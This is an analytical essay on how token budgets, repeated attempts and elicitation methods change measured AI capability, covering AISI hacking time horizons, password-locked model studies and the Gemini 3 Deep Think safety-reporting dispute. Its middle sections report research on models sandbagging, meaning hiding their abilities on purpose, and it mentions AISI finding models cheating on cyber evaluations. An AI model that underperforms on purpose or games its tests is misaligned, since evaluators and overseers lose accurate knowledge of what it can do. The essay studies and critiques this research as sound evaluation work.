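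AISI's blog gives a much bigger figure, largely because it starts from lower token budgets. Around the start of July, *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The paper's comparison starts at 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench, after most of that rise, and at 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, beyond the blog's whole range.

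The 25% is also probably a relative increase. The same post reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens, while the paper found only 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million. These curves never fall, so the gain over part of the range can't exceed the gain over all of it. If both figures describe the same runs, the 22% can't be percentage points. On the software benchmarks, where models averaged about 66% at the largest budgets, a relative gain of 25% would mean a rise of about 13 points, from 53% to 66%. A tester who stops at 1 million tokens would miss those 13 points, but one who already allows 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro has little reason to raise the limit.

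### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher by solving harder tasks, by solving the same tasks more often, or by solving them before the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes most lucky successes. *Reliability* is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve them.

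Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks in this analysis (the researchers left out The Last Ones because it is a single task). From the oldest model to the newest, reach rose by an estimated 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks and 25 on TerminalBench, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

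Token efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks, with no clear improvement on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the newest model needed about a quarter as many tokens per solved task as the oldest. This comparison may understate the improvement, because the newer models also solved harder tasks, which tend to take longer. On the 27 of these tasks that every model could solve, the newest used about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

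A small budget may therefore hide part of the difference between two models. If the newer one solves a hard task only after 20 million tokens, both models fail a test that stops at 2 million. Progress is also less even than the averages suggest. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Time horizons on hacking tasks

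In AISI's March tests, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would therefore cost about $3,550 per model, which is cheap for a government body and would be cheap for many criminal groups.

Irregular suggested judging affordability by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 runs cost $10 each and 4 succeed, the cost per success is $50. AISI found that this figure falls at first as the token budget rises, because more runs succeed, and then climbs as the extra tokens go to runs that fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants results cheaply. A larger budget may still produce more successes at a higher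 cost each, so that budget doesn't mark the limit of what the model can do.

AISI also expresses hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes at a given success rate. To estimate it, AISI fits a logistic curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. In its usual form, the fitted chance of success on a task that takes an expert *h* minutes is

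*p*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* ln *h*)),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers that best fit the results. Setting *p* to 80% gives a horizon of e^((*a* − ln 4)/*b*). Because the horizon is an exponential, a few more successes on the longest tasks can move it by hours.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported horizons measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI knew that the limit understated what models could do, but kept it to compare new models with old ones and because, without it, the best models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt without the limit.

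METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures time horizons on software tasks, discusses two ways to set a token budget in a July note. One is to fix the budget, which can keep models' scores apart when a larger budget would push them all towards 100%. The other is to raise the budget until the score levels off, as METR aimed to do in its own time-horizon tests. Raising the budget comes closer to measuring the most a model can do, but it needs tasks hard enough that the model still fails some.

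In July, AISI estimated horizons on its hacking tasks at token budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million. For the best models, the 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For another recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

Larger token budgets help because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI compared the time a human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. Token use rose with human time, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person 60 times as long takes an agent 60 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

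AISI also gives a rule of thumb: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise more steeply than the fitted power law. Taken literally, they mean an hour-long task needs about 1,000 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so they are too rough for setting a budget.

The 14-hour figure is also uncertain. In May, the longest task in the set took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the estimate is longer than any task it tested. The data strongly support a horizon well above 2 hours, but they aren't enough to distinguish 14 hours from, say, 20 with much confidence.

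### How the budget changes the trend

The larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

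AISI's earlier estimate, from February, was a doubling every 4.7 months, or about 143 days. The larger token budget explains only part of the drop from 143 days to 45. The February estimate covered models since late 2024 and came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both of which beat the trend. At the same 2.5-million-token budget, the newer set of models gives a doubling time of 67 to 91 days, and the larger budget accounts for the rest of the drop.

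Another weakness of time horizons as a measure of progress is that the same multiple can represent very different amounts of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 software tasks. For the AI systems, tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that took 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

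If AISI's hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, models with horizons in that range could seem to improve very fast without getting much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a horizon of 16 minutes at the small budget, would fall in that range. The rise from 2 hours to 14 hours would be outside it, so this problem casts more doubt on the trend than on the budget's effect for the best models.

### Extending a curve beyond the tested range

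High-budget tests are expensive, so it's tempting to run a cheap test and extend the line. In March, AISI reported that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It gave the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might solve 30% at 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million is a factor of 25, or log₂(25) ≈ 4.64 doublings. If the line is straight, each doubling adds

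(30 − 5) / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points.

This predicts about 17.5% at 10 million tokens and 35% at 100 million. To reach 80%, the model would need nearly 14 doublings of its starting budget, or about 31 billion tokens per attempt. The line also predicts a success rate of zero at about 1 million tokens and more than 100% at a large enough budget. A real curve must therefore bend somewhere, and the two points in the example don't show where.

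The slope also depends on which tasks are in the test. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, separates two reasons a model may use more tokens. One is that the task is long, just as a person needs more hours for a bigger job. The other is that the model is searching harder for a solution near the limit of its ability, where each improvement tends to take more tokens than the last. Both make a benchmark curve rise. If a test contains equal numbers of tasks at each doubling in length, longer tasks alone could produce a straight line on a logarithmic scale. That line would stop rising once the model had solved the longest task in the test, even if the model could handle much longer ones.

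Other research suggests that extrapolating from an agent's early progress can overestimate its later progress. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates solutions to programming problems with Elo scores, as in chess, and proves that the score from making independent attempts and keeping the best grows linearly with the logarithm of compute. Agents that work continuously on one solution can improve faster than this at first, but not after they have summarised their history a few times.

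Extrapolation can also miss a success that comes late in a run. A tester who stopped every run of The Last Ones at 20 million tokens would have seen no model finish, and extrapolating from those results would have predicted failure at any budget. A safer method is to test a few models at the full budget, check whether smaller-budget runs would have predicted their results, and use the forecast only for similar models and tasks. AISI is working on such forecasts but still lists their reliability as an open question.

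### Whether low scores underestimate a model

AISI concludes that tests with small budgets can seriously underestimate models. This is convincing when someone can pay for more tokens and recognise a correct answer, but less so when a user has to trust the model's answer.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' first answer was right in about 24% of runs on average, and they had submitted a right answer by the end in about 42%. Further attempts added 25.2 points when a model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. A researcher with a new question usually has nobody to tell her which answer is right, so the smaller gain is closer to what she could expect.

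Even 9.3 points may be too high, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, so a model could replace a correct answer with a wrong one and still get credit. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro was unaffected, since models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, having another model pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

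AISI's conclusion is strongest for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. But AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. On a defended network, hundreds of failed attempts could alert someone, and an attacker locked out after 1 million tokens would gain little from a budget of 50 million.

Cheating is another possible problem. On 21 July, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model with a bigger budget has more time to find a shortcut as well as a solution. Both count as success on a capability curve unless the tester checks how the model succeeded.

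In March, AISI acknowledged that METR's results suggested scores might not keep rising at high token budgets on all software tasks. The nearly flat results for SWE-Bench Pro in June support this. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also found diminishing returns and a plateau among models from every release period it examined. A low score is therefore clearly an underestimate only if scores were still rising with the token budget when the test stopped, or if another way of using the same tokens would have worked better.

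### Several attempts instead of one

The main curves in the June study show how a model performs in one long attempt. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, notes that single attempts usually level off, but that many shorter, independent attempts could match a run that kept improving. A plateau may therefore show only that the model would have done better by starting again.

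McFadyen and colleagues tested this by dividing the same total budget among ten shorter runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. At the largest budgets, the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. It rose by less than 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally benefited less, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

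The best division may lie between one long session and many short ones. On a shape-packing puzzle, *When Agents Slow Down* reports that three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355, with 100 million tokens in each case.

The largest gain from splitting the budget in the June study was on HealthBench, from 50.1% to 78.4%, but at least some of it probably comes from marking errors. Another AI model marked the answers, and in a check it scored 17% of them far too high and about as many far too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average, but they don't cancel when a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts passes, because a single answer marked too high is enough.

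### The Capability Frontier study

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, also argue that ordinary tests understate what AI can do, but they pool results from many models instead of giving one model a larger budget. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks, then calculated how well a user could do by sending each question to the model most likely to get it right.

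If μ_nl is the chance that model *l* answers question *n* correctly, the best single model scores the highest average of μ_nl over all *N* questions. Perfect selection scores

(1/*N*) × Σ_n max_l μ_nl,

because it can choose a different model for each question. On average, this made 54% fewer errors than the best single model on each benchmark.

This calculation can overstate accuracy because the researchers estimated each chance from only ten answers. Suppose all 21 models have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. After ten tries each, the luckiest will typically have about eight right answers, so choosing that model will seem to raise accuracy to 80%, even though it makes no difference. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this bias, which had inflated the measured accuracy by 1.2% on average. The correction makes the 54% more credible as an upper limit. A real system would still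 have to predict which model to use without seeing the answers.

The study's most striking figure, an 82% cut in errors, assumes much more. Every model answers every question ten times, and a perfect judge picks out a correct answer if there is one among the 210. The judge is also free. In the researchers' model, the resulting accuracy is

(1/*N*) × Σ_n [1 − Π_l (1 − π_nl)^10],

where π_nl is the estimated chance that model *l* is right and Π_l multiplies over all 21 models. This is the formula for repeated attempts from the first section, extended to several models.

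The claim in the paper's subtitle that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance is misleading. The 82% is the share of errors that perfect selection would remove. Average accuracy rose by 12.8 points, from 82.4% to 95.2%, while the average cost per question rose from about 17 cents to $9.34. Fowler and colleagues believe a system that stopped at the first correct answer could get the same gains for much less.

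On multiple-choice tests, a perfect judge can produce an excellent score by choosing among random guesses. GPQA Diamond's questions have four options, so if 21 models each guessed once at random, at least one would be right 1 − 0.75²¹ ≈ 99.8% of the time. The method therefore almost guarantees the study's score of 100% on that benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues avoided the problem on Humanity's Last Exam by removing the multiple-choice questions.

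Guessing is much less of a concern on Terminal-Bench 2.0, because the model has to complete a task. The best single model scored 40.8%, and choosing the best model for each task raised this to 49.0%. With ten attempts by every model and a perfect judge, the score reached 74.2%, at 47 times the cost. An operator whose tests reliably detect a correct solution could get some of that improvement.

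## Experiments on recovering withheld capability

AISI's tests measured how much models gain from larger token budgets. But a model can also score badly for reasons that more tokens don't fix. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who used such an introduction would underestimate these models, and a much larger token budget might not correct the error.

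The elicitation gap is the best score a model could achieve on a test minus the score the tester obtained. If a model could solve 70% of the tasks but solves only 20% in the test, the gap is 50 points. Normally the tester knows only the 20%, so cannot calculate the gap.

The best achievable score also needs a limit, because enough further training could teach a model almost anything. Greenblatt and colleagues count an ability as the model's own if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that asks the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability.

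### Ruling out the operator's settings

A low score may reflect the operator's choices, such as a small token budget, a low effort setting or missing tools. A tester who can see the configuration can relax each of these limits in turn and check whether the score rises.

If a model still scores low at generous settings, it may lack the ability, or its own behaviour may be holding the score down. Researchers call a model's concealment of what it can do sandbagging. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a developer could deliberately train a model to sandbag, or cause it to do so by accident in a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. A model might also sandbag for reasons of its own. In each case the configuration would look normal, so the tester has to work on the model itself rather than its settings.

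### Building a model with a known hidden level

Greenblatt and colleagues made the gap measurable by building models whose best score they knew. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, as an outside tester would have to. The share recovered is

(*S*_after − *S*_locked) / (*S*_password − *S*_locked),

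where *S*_locked is the score without the password, *S*_password the score with it, and *S*_after the score once the tester has tried a recovery method. If these are 20%, 70% and 60%, the method recovered 80% of the gap.

The main experiments tested models of about 7 billion weights, from the Deepseek and Mistral families, on programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and the multiple-choice test MMLU. The researchers gave the locked models further training (fine-tuning) on correct answers from other sources, such as GPT-4. On tasks with long answers, one of these answers was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from than a full solution.

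Recovery was weaker when the demonstrations were poor. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below how well they performed with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this result weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people or models who write the demonstrations, this kind of training may never reveal all of it.

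Testers who can recognise a good answer but can't write one can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successes. In one version, the locked model made 640 attempts per round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. After 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in finding mistakes. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak one and rarely produced a success to reward. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts produces about six successes in a round of 640, but if it succeeds once in 10,000, only about 6% of rounds contain any.

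These models may also have been unusually easy to unlock because the researchers added the lock late, to models that already had the ability. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as much data. A password is a very simple condition, and real withholding could depend on context in more complicated ways.

### Where recovery fails

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared more recovery methods on locked versions of models such as Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. According to a summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden ability, but only fine-tuning worked on programming. Steering, which adds fixed values to a model's activations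 (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes), failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues tested that recommendation on eleven password-locked models of their own, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap on multiple-choice science questions. Adding random noise to the weights, which some earlier researchers had found useful, recovered at most 3%. A different form of steering, which sets selected activations to the values they have when the model performs honestly, recovered 94% to 101%.

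A tester needs examples of the model performing honestly before using this method as an apparently easier replacement for fine-tuning. The researchers could get those examples by using the password. In a test on dangerous knowledge, a version that didn't use the password recovered only about 28% of the gap. Examples from one kind of withholding also helped little with another.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) ran their own comparison of recovery methods on Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Some models had the ordinary password lock, and others had a second layer of training intended to resist recovery. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly after each method.

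| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, Instruct | Harder lock, base | Harder lock, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Tester writes the start of the reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

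On the ordinary lock, putting five examples in the prompt worked far better than fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect recoveries that Le and colleagues report. The number of demonstrations may explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues studied recovery from small sets of demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Results also varied widely between repeated trials. A tester who fine-tunes a model once and sees no improvement has therefore learned very little about whether the model has the capability.

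Prompting is just as unpredictable. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed four unlocked models to answer MMLU questions wrongly. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Full fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 64% and Mistral-24B to 68%.

In some tests, no method overcame the harder lock. On Le and colleagues' own version, nothing they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability, since it scored within 4 points of its original level when given the password.

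The way a tester marks answers can also make recovery look more complete than it is. On a released model with the harder lock, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues checked only which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35%.

### A test with the answers hidden from the testers

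In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were withholding ability. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a more realistic exercise. One team prepared five models, two of which withheld ability on at least one test, and a second team had to work out which models were withholding. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, the second team correctly identified one withholding model, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three ordinary models.

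The testers then had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. They got two out of five right, still below the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Five models and one team of testers are too few to estimate an error rate, but the exercise shows how the mistakes arose.

Training on a single correct demonstration restored both withholding models to full performance on the tasks where they had held back. The testers had missed one of the models because it withheld only on a hacking test that involved tools, and they ran out of time to train it on tasks of that kind. Training it on demonstrations from other tasks did not improve its performance on the hacking test.

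Training also raised the scores of ordinary models, in one case by 10 points on graduate-level science questions. The testers took this as a sign of withholding. Even when a model really was withholding, its score could rise by more than the amount withheld. On the hacking test, one demonstration added about 35 points, while the password added only 13. Someone who treated all 35 points as hidden ability would have overestimated the withholding nearly threefold.

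Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on the evaluation task as a precaution. This makes sense for a safety evaluation, because a model whose score jumps after one demonstration poses a danger whatever kept the score low before. But the jump alone is much too weak as evidence of deception, because the tester would also need to know why the earlier score was low.

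### The access testers need

A tester with ordinary API access can show that a model has an ability by finding a prompt that brings it out. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives an example that concerns behaviour rather than skill. GPT-5 scored 5.91 on a measure of holding back unwanted advice, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 8.27. A single instruction to show restraint raised GPT-5's score to 9.32. GPT-5 clearly had the ability, although the size of such gains depended on who graded the replies. The study acknowledges that testing from outside cannot establish which part of GPT-5's training produced the low default.

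Failing to find a better prompt is much weaker evidence about what a model can do than finding one. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, one model that was withholding capability responded less to prompts than some ordinary models did. Prompts that seemed unrelated to the task also sometimes raised ordinary models' scores, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been withholding capability. API access therefore supports claims about the minimum a model can do.

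To claim that a model can't do something, a tester needs permission to train it, good demonstrations of the same task, and enough time. A developer can allow the training without handing over the weights by running it on its own computers. Reinforcement learning requires the same permission, plus a reliable way to grade thousands of answers. If the score stays low after a serious effort, the claim becomes much more credible, but the experiments with harder locks show that it can still be wrong.

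Methods that read or edit activations need deeper access to the model than prompting does, and sometimes add too little to justify the effort. On the two ordinary password locks, the model scored 57.8% and 51.4% when the prompt included five solved examples, which any API user could supply. When Niyigaba and colleagues also switched off selected parts of the model, the scores rose only to 58.4% and 52.7%. A sensible tester would try the simplest methods first and report the highest score from any of them.

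### What tools and further training are worth

Locked models are artificial, but ordinary models have elicitation gaps too, because testers may leave out tools or techniques that others will use. To compare such improvements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the compute-equivalent gain of each. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with a tool, and a model without the tool would need training compute *C*′ to match it. The gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 20 means that testers who leave out the tool miss as much improvement on that test as 20 times the training compute would give.

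Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers. Some of their estimates were:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
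| A harness that plans and searches | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the figures are lower bounds. For example, a small version of GPT-3 with a model to pick its answers beat a version that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the answer-picking model was equivalent to at least that increase in compute. For other estimates, the researchers assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. In one comparison, about 200 times the compute added 20 points, while a better way of training the answer-picking model added 8 points. The better training method was therefore equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

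The straight-line assumption can be badly wrong. On another mathematics benchmark it gave a gain of 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of the estimates in that group were implausibly high. A huge gain may mean only that more training compute barely improves scores on that test. Researchers also tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their techniques do best. The gains from different techniques can't simply be multiplied together, because two techniques may fix the same weakness.

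The numbers are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models such as GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into the models they sell, so adding these techniques to a current model would improve it much less. But the compute required still matters for judging a test. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, so many people who could never train a large model could afford to improve one whose weights they had.

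For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommended testing for dangerous capabilities with the best improvements available, treating the result as a lower bound, and applying safeguards before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Their estimates don't show how large the margin below that level should be, because a multiple of training compute doesn't translate directly into points on a capability test, such as one for hacking.

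METR (2024) offered practical guidance in an example test protocol in March 2024, and suggested that its elicitation advice could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities. METR's *autonomy evals guide* covers how to estimate capability when testers may not have elicited all of it. It also warns that testers who wrongly dismiss failures as spurious may overestimate the model. METR called the protocol a "beta" and an early working draft, numbered 0.1, so a developer that cites it is following a proposal, not an agreed standard.

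## Gemini 3 Deep Think: which compute budget a safety evaluation should cover

Deep Think is a mode that gives Google's Gemini models extra test-time compute for hard problems. In February 2026, Google released a much stronger version of it without a model card or any safety results. Critics complained that such a jump in capability needed its own assessment. Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing the point. He argued that outsiders could already get similar results by running existing models with more compute, so the safety reports on those models should have covered that level of capability.

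### The release and the missing model card

Google announced Gemini 3 Deep Think in November 2025, alongside the ordinary model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google promised in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* to give safety testers access to the mode before releasing it to subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a paid plan. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that frontier safety tests in Deep Think mode gave results "consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment". The wording suggests that Google added this result after first publishing the card, but the card gives no revision date.

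The upgrade was released on 12 February 2026, according to a repost of the announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think* (2026). Google's original announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, says Ultra subscribers could use the new version immediately, and selected researchers, engineers and companies could use it through the API. The announcement lists benchmark scores but contains no safety results.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the system card, and wrote that it "seems nuts" if Google had not produced one. He also worried that if companies that disclose risks attract criticism while those that disclose nothing avoid it, companies will have an incentive not to disclose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced Calvin's post in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

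Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro about a week after the upgrade. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes the model as the "core intelligence" behind the new Deep Think, so the upgraded mode had been running on an unreleased model. Google launched the mode as Gemini 3 Deep Think, although Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* now uses the later number. Anyone who relied on the Gemini 3 Pro card in mid-February was therefore reading about a different model from the one behind the upgraded mode. OpenAI had caused similar confusion by selling a different model under the name o3.

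Scores from the announcements and the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card show how much difference the new model made. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 37.5% |
| Deep Think, November 2025 | 45.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 44.4% |
| Deep Think, February 2026 | 84.6% | 48.4% |

The upgraded Deep Think scored 53.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro without using Deep Think. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gains were 10.9 points for Deep Think and 6.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro without it. Most of the improvement that alarmed the critics therefore came from new weights, so the case for a new assessment is stronger than it looked at the time.

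### Google's reply and its later results

Google's reply is known mainly from Mowshowitz's account. He reports that Google corrected an initial statement, then said the upgrade's extra capability did not technically trigger the requirements of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Google added that it had run extra safety tests anyway and would share them soon. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but said that both the delay and the claim that they were optional were unacceptable.

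Google DeepMind published the results later in February in its model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). It had run a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode" and compared the results with its critical capability levels, the points at which Google thinks a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Each level has a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed the alert threshold for hacking, as had Gemini 3 Pro, but stayed below the critical level. It did not reach the alert thresholds in the other four areas.

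Some abilities had clearly improved. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks, scored so that 1 matches a human expert's reference solution. The average score was 1.27 in Deep Think mode, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, which was to speed up a program that took 300 seconds, the human solution cut the time to 94 seconds and Gemini's cut it to 47. In tests of whether a model understands its own situation, Gemini succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently.

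More surprisingly, Gemini did considerably worse at hacking with Deep Think than without it once Google accounted for the cost of inference. Even with a lot of compute, there was no sign that Deep Think made the model more capable at hacking.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company's hacking tests estimate how much a model would cut an attacker's costs. It therefore makes sense to include the cost of running the model. Suppose part of an attack would take $5,000 of an expert's time. If the ordinary mode does it for $50 and Deep Think does it for $500, Deep Think saves the attacker less, although both succeed. But this measure is of little use for judging work that the ordinary mode can't do at any price. The finding about high compute is more reassuring because it covers that case.

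Google's result is also hard to interpret, because the card gives no token counts, costs or numbers of parallel attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, found that recent models did much better on hacking tasks when given larger token budgets. Both findings could be right. Google described the 2.5 version of Deep Think as testing several hypotheses at once, which may help more with a hard question than with a long attack where each step depends on the last. If so, Google's result would show that Deep Think is a poor way to use compute for hacking, but other ways of using extra compute could still help.

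Mowshowitz thought a brief summary was far better than nothing but still set a poor precedent for a frontier model. There is no evidence that Google was hiding a dangerous result. The tests it described after the release support its claim that the mode was below its critical levels. But the public had to take that claim on trust for about a week, and outsiders still can't check it without the test settings.

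### What Google did in 2025

Google had treated an earlier version of Deep Think differently, publishing a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) on 1 August 2025. It ran full evaluations because of what it called "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 21.6% to 34.8%, and on the AIME mathematics contest from 88.0% to 99.2%.

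Google's evaluations showed that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach the early alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not yet rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, so it added safeguards as a precaution. In its November report, Google DeepMind wrote that further analysis had confirmed the model was below the critical level, and that Deep Think was the first of its models to reach the alert threshold.

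This is good evidence that testing a high-compute mode separately can be worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about the effect of compute itself, because Google had also given Gemini 2.5 Deep Think extra training, including new reinforcement learning techniques and a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. Part of the improvement may have come from that training.

Google was also facing complaints about late safety reporting around this time. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) covers a letter complaining that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "minimal" and gave no substantive detail about outside tests. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, an expert had earlier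 called the same card "meager", and Google had said that a fuller technical report would follow once the final version was available. That history gave critics less reason to wait in February.

### The case for testing each new mode

The critics' argument doesn't depend on whether the weights changed, because a safety report is supposed to describe what a product can do, and subscribers who switch on Deep Think get that mode's capabilities. If a developer could greatly improve a model's performance after release and call the change a setting, it could avoid an assessment whenever the improvement came from compute or software.

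When Mowshowitz still thought the upgrade was a harness around Gemini 3 Pro, he argued that someone had left out an assessment however good the harness was. If it was no better than what outsiders could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar harness before releasing the model, and other companies should have done the same with theirs. If it was appreciably better, it needed its own tests.

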